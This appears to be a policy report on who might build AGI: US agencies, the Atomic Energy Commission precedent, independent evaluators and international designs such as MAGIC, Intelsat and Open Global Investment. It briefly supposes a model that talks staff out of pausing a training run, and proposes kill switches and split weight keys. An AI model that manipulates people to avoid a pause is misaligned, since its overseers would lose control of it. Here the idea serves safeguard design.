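| **Government laboratory** | 4% | It could hire researchers if the government banned private AGI work | It would start far behind the companies |
| **Nationalization partway through** | 4% | A disaster could make officials act suddenly | Officials may not recognise the crucial training run in time |
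| **Legal compulsion of a company** | 3% | A rival country's breakthrough could call for a quick response | Companies don't need forcing |

If the government led the project, participants saw a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. Four of them reasoned that a security agency would probably run it because national security would be the main motive.

#### Why the historical record gave a higher figure

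The organisers had also collected 35 past American innovations and checked which ones came out of government-led projects. They sorted them into five classes:

- general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy: 40% government-led
- ambitious science and engineering: 63%
- technologies with both helpful and harmful uses: 57%
- projects that cost more than 0.1% of US output: 78%
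- earlier AI breakthroughs: 23%.

A forecasting tool built from these cases gave a 59% chance that the government would lead. The tool estimates how much each feature, such as a very high cost, changes the chance of government leadership, then combines the effects for an AI that has all five features. A simple average of the five percentages would be 52%. The result is very uncertain because there are so few cases, and its 90% range ran from 21% to 88%.

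Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing this record, but mostly by small amounts. They had good reasons to stay below 59%. One participant noted that the government has led fewer such projects since the Cold War. The class of expensive projects also looks like a worse guide now than it did in 2025. Its high percentage makes sense if only governments can afford such projects, but the four biggest American cloud companies planned to invest about 2% of US output in 2026, 20 times the threshold for that class.

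The record points even more strongly to the military. A simple average across the classes suggests a 77% chance of military or intelligence control, though the organisers hadn't calculated this average in time to show participants.

#### What 2026 changed

The participants made these forecasts before the government ordered an AI company to cut off foreign users or talked about owning shares in one. Three of them thought the political climate ruled out nationalization, but prominent politicians and economists have since proposed it. These developments should raise the chance of a government-led project.

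But four participants also argued that the government would be too slow to lead if the tenfold speed-up came within a few years. By October 2026, AI was contributing enough to Anthropic's research that METR investigated how much, and no federal agency had begun an AGI project. On balance, the events of 2026 probably made the government less likely to lead the first project to reach the tenfold speed-up, and more likely to take a copy of the finished model. Three participants expected officials to take a copy, which wouldn't count as leading.

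### Comparing the candidates

It isn't clear who in Washington is in charge of AI. The Commerce Department signed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, received Amazon's warning about the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October President Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Clayton, the intelligence director, whose Super Intelligence Force also includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance.

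A committee of senior officials can settle disputes between agencies, but it can't run a laboratory. The table compares five bodies that could.

| | Expertise | Secrecy | Hiring | Accountability | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Department and intelligence agencies** | Weapons research, cyberattack and defence | Very strong | Vetting would exclude many foreign researchers | Congress, mostly behind closed doors | They would be the main users of a military AGI |
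| **Energy Department and its laboratories** | Supercomputers, nuclear weapons, managing contractors | Strong in the weapons laboratories | Contractors do most of it, outside civil service rules | Congress, with an outside safety board for nuclear weapons sites | It relies on AI companies for its science programme |
| **Commerce Department and its testing centre** | Testing AI models | Can test in classified settings | Little money to compete with companies | No law protects the centre or defines its job | The department also promotes American business |
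| **New civilian agency** | Whatever it takes over or recruits | Has to build it | Congress could allow high salaries | Depends on the law that creates it | Few at first |
| **Public corporation** | Whatever it takes over or recruits | Has to build it | Can pay market salaries | A board, with less control by Congress | It needs to earn money |

The Defense Department has the biggest budget, and three participants in the workshop thought it would find the most support for more spending. The intelligence agencies are also keen to be involved. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But a military project could lose many of its foreign researchers because of security vetting. It would also put the best AI and the armed forces under the same command, which would make a coup easier.

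The Energy Department is more used to working with outsiders than the Defense Department is. Universities and companies run all but one of its 17 national laboratories, so a scientist can work on a secret project there without joining the civil service. It also has more supercomputers. These strengths suit a consortium, which participants thought was the most likely form for a government-led project.

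Its weakness is that it has little experience building frontier AI, so company researchers would have to do most of the work. It also designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads, so it isn't a purely civilian choice.

A new agency can open within months if it absorbs an existing one. NASA opened in October 1958, about two months after Congress created it, because it took over an aviation research agency with roughly 8,000 staff. No government body today has a comparable team of frontier AI researchers to hand over, so a new AI agency would have to take over part of a company or recruit while the race went on.

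A public corporation could pay its researchers what companies pay and sell access to its models. In 1993 a government corporation took over the Energy Department's uranium enrichment plants. The government sold the corporation to investors in 1998, and it went bankrupt in 2014. An AI corporation that depended on sales would have the same reason to rush as a private company, which defeats much of the purpose of a state project.

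The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) includes a more modest body among its options. This is a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence about AI with planning for emergencies. It would be useful whether or not the government ever builds AGI. The paper came out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, where speakers were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI.

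### How civilians took over the atomic bomb

The United States made a similar choice after the Second World War. The Army had run the Manhattan Project. In October 1945 Congress considered a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have let serving officers help run a permanent atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, and on 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, took over from the Army.

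The Commission owned nearly all of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Contractors did most of the work, as they had during the war. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for example, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. A committee of scientists advised the commissioners, another committee represented the armed forces, and a joint committee of Congress supervised them all.

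Civilian control didn't make the programme peaceful. In 1949 the scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners voted against it three to two, but President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. The country had about ten atomic bombs when the Commission took over and more than 18,000 nuclear weapons by 1960. Civilian control did give the doubters a formal chance to object before Truman decided, which they might not have had under the Army.

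The bigger problem was that the Commission judged the safety of its own work. In the 1950s it tested bombs in Nevada while assuring people downwind that the fallout wouldn't hurt them. Congress apologised to them in 1990 and set up a compensation scheme. From 1954 the Commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

Congress split the Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors, while the weapons work went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. That department largely judged its own safety until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to inspect its weapons sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the department has to let the board in and answer its recommendations, but is free to reject them.

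It took 28 years to separate promotion from regulation for reactors, and 42 years to get an outside safety board for weapons sites. A government that expects AI to advance much faster than nuclear technology did should keep promotion and regulation separate from the start.

The comparison has limits because in 1946 the government already owned the bomb programme, and Congress only had to move it from military to civilian control. An AI agency would have to get its technology from companies, which would probably demand a say in how the agency was run.

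### Should the builder judge its own work?

Builders know their own systems best and are the first to see when something goes wrong. If a separate agency did all the safety work, builders might stop thinking about safety and hide problems from the inspectors. In 1983 the US National Research Council considered this question for hazardous chemicals. It wanted a clear distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, because people who have already decided may skew the estimate to support their decision. But it did not recommend separate staff for the two jobs, because it feared the two groups would communicate badly.

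Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AGI justifies going further, because pressure to beat a rival country could distort the estimates. This seems right, at least for the final decision. Builders should test their own models and share the results, but people with no stake in the project's success should run separate tests and decide whether it may continue.

The Commerce Department's testing centre already has people who could do some of this. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its experience shows fairly well what an independent evaluator needs.

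An evaluator needs access to the models, which the centre mostly has. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often remove safeguards so that it can see what a model can really do. The centre can also borrow experts through a taskforce that includes the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. An evaluator of a secret AGI project would need still more access, including training records and the right to interview staff.

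Money is a bigger difficulty. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. One bill in Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft would allow $100 million, which is still small next to a project costing hundreds of billions.

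The centre also has no authority, since no law requires companies or other agencies to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on what happened.

Its leaders have no protection from political pressure either. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) states that by November the centre's officials had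 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Finally, an evaluator has to be able to publish. In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre still wasn't publishing its research in November and had no permanent leader, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) notes. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced in August that it had finished the government's voluntary testing framework, but disclosed neither the document nor the tests.

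The White House has a reasonable argument for bringing the centre closer. An official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, and test results are useless if they never reach the people who make decisions. Britain's institute is also close to its government. The institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, which seems to have given it more influence than its American counterpart. But companies still include the British institute's findings in public reports on their models. Close ties to government are more dangerous when the officials who receive unwelcome findings can also keep them secret.

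Clayton's job makes this worse. The president has asked him to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and his Force is also supposed to carry out the safety accord with the companies. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same combination of duties from 1954.

Some members of Congress have talked about moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's job is to help business grow. Energy would be a good place for the centre if the government only ever regulated AI, but not if Energy also ran an AGI project. A small independent commission with Senate-confirmed members and its own budget would work in either case. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether to make the centre a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

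### Rules for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for an AGI project under direct government control. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Most of the features would also suit a company building AGI under a government contract.

| Feature | What it involves | Would it suit a contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting and dissent** | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, and a protected way for staff to object | Yes, as contract terms |
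| **Pauses** | Staff can stop a training run, and each new stage needs evidence that it is safe | Yes |
| **Expert board** | Outside experts approve larger training runs and new internal uses of a model | Yes, if a law gives the board power over the company |
| **Audit and risk estimates** | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Yes |
| **Geopolitics division** | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises | No, the government should do this itself |
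| **Verification project** | A laboratory develops ways to check that countries keep to an AI treaty | No, though chipmakers could help |
| **Plan for automated research** | Limits on what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | Yes |

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. They would also report each time effective computing power grew by a set amount, and the choice of amount would greatly affect how often they reported. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that the AI companies' own policies required new tests after effective computing power doubled at OpenAI, quadrupled at Anthropic and grew sixfold at Google DeepMind. A 64-fold increase would mean six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

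Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped at once, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. One designated person would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of a pause. The staff who asked for the pause would explain why within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could misuse this power, but only briefly.

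After a pause, and before each major stage, the builders would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe to continue. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve. For example, if four of its five members had to approve, any two could block the next stage.

Congress would have to give the board this power by law, or it would be like the nuclear weapons board, whose advice the Energy Department can reject. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise who would judge only whether the work was safe, leaving strategy to others. Choosing them would be harder than choosing nuclear engineers, because people disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had tended to see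 the risk differently. Whoever appoints the board could therefore influence its decisions through the choice of members.

She would also keep the people who track foreign rivals separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less careful.

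The limits on automated research may be the hardest to keep. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours a week reviewing it. A team that now spends 100 hours a week on reviews would need 3,000, or about 75 people working full time. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up for this reason, but a government in a race would be tempted to raise that limit.

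A contractor's staff might need more legal protection. A 2013 law protects government contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a danger from AI may be serious without being specific. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

A contractor would also resist strict rules that didn't bind its competitors. A law that applied the rules on reporting, pauses and audits to all frontier developers would avoid this problem, and legislators wouldn't have to wait for a government project to pass it.

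Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for AI much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to stop at some point until researchers learn how. A government unwilling to accept that delay will probably weaken or ignore the rules the first time they hold up the project.

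## Should several countries build AGI together?

A joint project could give more countries a say in AGI than an American project would, but nobody has found a reliable way to stop the country that hosts the computers from taking over the project. It would take years to set up, and no such project was publicly known in December 2026. In the meantime, countries that can't build AGI alone have more modest options, such as pooling money for research and using their place in the chip supply chain to bargain for access.

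Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a joint project with one run by the US government alone. Foreign partners could make it harder for an American president to use AGI to become a dictator, other countries would be more likely to accept the result, and pooled resources might produce a longer lead. The main drawbacks are bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. Forethought tentatively favours a joint project, though this is in tension with its 2024 guess that merging Western AI companies would do more harm than good.

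### Five designs

| | Who owns the model | Who votes | Who may use it | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research centre like CERN** | Member states jointly | One vote per country, if it copied CERN | Anyone, if it published results as CERN does | Allowed |
| **MAGIC** | The consortium | Member states, under a treaty | Members, after safety checks | Banned above a set amount of computing power |
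| **"Intelsat for AGI"** | Countries and companies that invest | Countries, by size of investment | Members, with limited access for countries that stop frontier training | Members ban them, and other countries lose AI trade if they continue |
| **US-led allied partnership** | The United States, its allies and companies | The US government decides after consulting allies | The United States first, then allies and licensed companies | Allowed at first, later pushed to join |
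| **Open Global Investment** | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, some with more votes per share | Customers, under the host government's rules | Allowed, unless governments back one company |

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Bostrom points out that spies are little threat to particle physics, whereas secrets would be very hard to keep in an AGI project with staff from all over the world. A CERN-style centre also wouldn't stop companies or governments from building AGI themselves. It seems better suited to research that everyone should see, such as ways of testing whether a model is safe.

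*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium with a heavily guarded facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member countries would ban such training elsewhere, make cloud companies block large training runs, and keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. The facility would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on to more capable models only after proving the first ones safe. Its first products would probably be scientific discoveries, which it could share with every member at little cost.

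Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ operations. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about six times that, so the ban would have outlawed a university model more than a year behind the frontier. The researchers expected to lower the limit as algorithms improved, which would extend the ban to more ordinary research. They chose not to address whether governments would agree to any of this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any country that joined it.

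Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a smaller partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, based on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. Allies who paid more towards the F-35 got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. In the AI partnership, the US government would make the decisions, and its allies could object or leave. The partners would first train one pilot model in the United States, in a data centre guarded by American security agencies. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it, so that other projects would have to join.

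Belfield compares a multinational project with a private project and an American government project. In his judgment, the multinational project ranks first for legitimacy, safety and keeping the peace, second for security, and last for feasibility. He admits that the F-35, a fighter jet developed by several countries, became notorious for running late and over budget. He thinks allies could persuade Washington to include them because American AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. They could also threaten to build a rival project together, but the threat isn't very credible because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

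### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the best precedent for sharing a technology that one country dominates. In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead to build the network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country brought in partners because a shared system would win it friends in the Cold War. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T that mainly served rich countries.

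Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries on the network. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites, earned a return on their investment and got votes in proportion to how much they would use the system. Negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes.

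The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes to get its way. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, including budgets and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5%. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

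The interim agreements also promised a renegotiation, and everyone expected it to weaken American control.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **American votes** | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | Never above 40% |
| **Manager** | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| **Members' separate regional systems** | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

By then the United States had most of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

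### Would the same bargain work for AGI?

Forethought's 2026 note proposes a plan based on this history, which it describes as unfinished work. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

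The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. But major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The founders' agreement matters more because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would put it past the two-thirds mark on its own, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

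The comparison with satellites fails in several ways. Intelsat tied countries' votes to their use of the system, so the American share was bound to fall as other countries made more calls. With AGI, the same rule might give the country with the most chips more control every year, because it can run the most copies. Forethought's plan avoids this by tying votes to investment.

A promise to renegotiate would also be worth less for AGI than it was for satellites. European countries waited nine years for a better deal on satellites and lost little by waiting. If controlling AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, it might have no reason to keep its promise.

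Intelsat, the satellite consortium that several countries formed in 1964, differs from a joint AGI project in two ways. It could stay mostly commercial because armed forces built their own satellite systems, whereas an AGI that can run a factory can probably also plan a cyberattack, so countries sharing one would probably also be sharing a weapon. Governments also controlled the rockets in the 1960s, while private companies today own most of the AI chips and employ most of the researchers.

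Other differences make a deal easier. The United States needs its allies' chip industries in a way it never needed their satellite technology. The gains from AGI could also be so large that even a 1% share would be worth having.

To prevent an American takeover, Forethought would put half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country a switch that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, at least two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought includes this step only "if technically feasible", and it may not be, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which gives whoever guards the building a chance to copy them.

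### Could foreign shareholders do the job instead?

Bostrom's Open Global Investment would need no new international organisation. Companies would keep building AGI under the laws of their home country, while people, pension funds and governments around the world bought their shares. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20% of a company. Investors would share the profits and have some say in how the companies behaved.

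Bostrom hopes this would make a race less desperate. A government that expected to profit from an American AGI would have less reason to sabotage it. He doesn't think shares would persuade any rival to abandon its own project today, but they might be enough if it became obvious that racing was extremely dangerous.

The plan could cover several competing companies or a single one that governments helped get ahead, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. He would let some shares carry 10 or 1,000 votes instead of one. Shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, and founders might hold the shares with the most votes. That could leave ordinary foreign investors with very little influence. If a company had 900 shares with one vote each, 90 with 10 votes each and 10 with 1,000 votes each, the holders of the last 10 would own 1%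 of the company and have about 85% of the votes.

#### Protecting the shares from seizure

Foreigners will pay for a stake in AGI only if they expect to keep it. Bostrom thinks AGI companies would be tempting targets for seizure because they could make enormous profits, matter greatly to national security, employ few people and get the blame for mass unemployment. The host government would therefore promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign investors to sell, ideally in laws and treaties. Companies could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad. Rich and powerful shareholders in the host country would also have reason to resist a seizure.

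He also suggests a technical lock. Suppose nine countries each have a secret key, and the data centres keep running only while at least four of the nine send a regular signal. Any six countries could then shut them down by staying silent, but no country could do so alone. A host government might still find a way to remove the lock, especially if it had time to prepare.

In 2026, American politics was moving away from promises never to nationalize AI companies. The Sanders bill would halve every shareholder's stake in large AI companies, including foreigners'. Such a promise would also limit what the government could do in an emergency, although Bostrom's plan would still let it block dangerous products or halt development on safety grounds.

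#### Why it suits a short wait for AGI

If AGI is only a few years away, there may be no time to negotiate a treaty and build an organisation from nothing. Stock markets and company law already exist, and courts have long protected property. Private investors would supply most of the money, and the AI companies would probably prefer this plan to a government takeover. Governments could add a treaty later.

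In June 2025 Bostrom thought the world was already fairly close to his model, since anyone could buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta. If Anthropic goes public as planned, ownership will move a little closer to that model, but control will hardly change because public shareholders will have so little say.

#### Money and the host state

One objection to shareholder control is that people with more money can buy more votes, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that an American government project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares how unequal the two would be using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for share ownership around the world is about 0.90 to 0.92, while for an American project it would be 0.96 even if every American had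 an equal stake. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people too poor to invest.

This is a good reply about profits but a weaker one about power. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes in America's biggest companies, mostly through shares bought with other people's savings. Bostrom compares these fund managers to elected politicians, but savers can't vote them out and can only move their money.

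The host state's power to restrict access is a bigger problem. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic before the US government's order of June 2026. The order didn't affect their shares, but their citizens lost access to the company's best models within hours. The United States could do the same under Bostrom's plan without breaking any promise about property. Shares may give a country a claim on AGI's profits, but they do very little for its defence. Bostrom accepts that rivals who feared such restrictions would continue their own projects.

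### What can countries do if they can't be first?

Europe has money, good universities and a huge market, but it isn't close to leading in AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025; reissued May 2026) found that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power and attracted about 6% of its AI venture capital. Its strongest advantage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

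Negele and colleagues consider whether Europe should join an American project, buy AI from abroad, specialize in parts of the industry or pool resources with other countries, but they don't choose among these options. They want the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI, ideally within six months. They also suggest sorting uses of AI by how much control Europe needs over them. Military and intelligence systems would probably need full European control, while an office assistant could come from an ordinary foreign supplier.

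Joining an American project could give Europe better AI than it could build alone, but the US government hadn't started one by December 2026. The United Arab Emirates has taken a similar approach by working with American companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the country's AI spending since 2024 at about $148 billion, including work on a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus. The UAE has to accept export conditions and limits on working with China in return for American chips.

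**Buying access.** A country that buys access risks being cut off, and it can't get the models that companies keep for themselves. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) urges Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about these models, which would at least give them some warning.

Some Europeans would offer American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for data centres in exchange for access. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that this would make Europe more dependent. Bostrom's argument suggests the opposite, because a country can seize a data centre on its own soil if the Americans break their word. But the seized chips would be of limited use without the best models to run on them.

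**Specializing.** Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that smaller powers could supply chip technology, host data centres, test models independently, or check that the United States and China were keeping to an agreement. These roles cost far less than building AGI. Control over chipmaking machines is the strongest bargaining tool, but a threat to stop selling them will be much less effective once the United States has enough chips to build AGI.

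Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that a group of them can keep some independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says Britain should help organise such a group. Canada is building its own capacity and joining coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

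Pooling resources is hard even inside the EU. Its members can pass AI rules by a qualified majority, but many decisions about budgets and taxes need unanimity. Negele and colleagues note that Hungary once delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine with its veto.

#### What Europe has started

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint research laboratory in Paris, with support from the European Commission. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. The countries would pool more than €1 billion and 100 million chip-hours a year. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

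The laboratory will be tiny by American standards. A hundred million chip-hours equals about 11,400 chips running all year, and OpenAI expected to have more than a million chips by the end of 2025.

But that is enough for one serious training run. If the chips were like Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, a year's supply would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The laboratory would have almost nothing left for experiments, though, and it doesn't know Anthropic's methods. Looking for new kinds of AI is therefore sensible, since copying the leaders would leave it permanently behind.

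The EU is also helping to pay for much larger data centres. In July it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Earlier plans called for at least 100,000 advanced chips in each, so seven would have at least 700,000 if that figure still holds. Many companies and researchers would share the gigafactories, which may also open too late. An EU envoy said Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

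### Could a joint project keep up and keep its secrets?

Intelsat, a satellite network, took two years to go from an American law to an international agreement, and another five to cover the world. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has been much slower. The countries behind it signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. AI could change completely in that time.

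Forethought thinks a small group of countries could move fast by signing an interim deal first, as Intelsat's founders did. Hiring an existing AI company would also save years, because its researchers could continue their work. But the fastest joint project would then be run by an American company, mostly under American control, and would give partner countries the least say.

Leaks create a similar conflict. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen who came with the British team. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that its own agencies could guard the data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban on other projects but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Either approach would probably reduce leaks, but countries without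 access to the work would have to trust those that had it.

### Who would stay outside?

A country might prefer to let others pay and then enjoy the results. Intelsat dealt with this by giving members votes and profits in return for their money. Buying a similar stake in AGI could be expensive. If Forethought's project cost $1 trillion, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or nearly $19 billion each if they split it equally. An equal share would be around 7% of New Zealand's yearly output, so the founders would have to divide the bill according to wealth.

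Europe's new laboratory faces a different kind of free riding because it will work in the open. If it discovers a better kind of AI, American and Chinese companies can use the idea too, and they have far more chips. Sharing discoveries this way may be fine for science, but it won't make Europe independent.

Countries could also free ride by training frontier models while everyone else held back. Forethought would offer outsiders shares, cheap access and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty if they stopped, and would cut off AI-related trade if they didn't. This might work on a small country that needs foreign chips, but it is much less likely to work on China, which has its own AI companies and is building its own chip industry.

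Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of theft is too great. But leaving China out could make a race or a war more likely, and an alliance of rich democracies might look even more threatening to Beijing than the United States alone. He answers that involving allies would make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, and that the partnership could show China some of its safety tests. Forethought would invite China to join later and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, which is an odd choice given that Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips.

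China may find it easier to join an agreement not to build advanced AI than a project to build it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries that stop advancing towards superintelligence, with each of the two using its own means to check on the other. They would have to reveal where their chips are, but not share model weights or research methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a proposal to end such a ban only after countries have created a cautious, globally monitored project. Starting with a ban makes sense, because two governments are very unlikely to share a data centre before they can check each other's.
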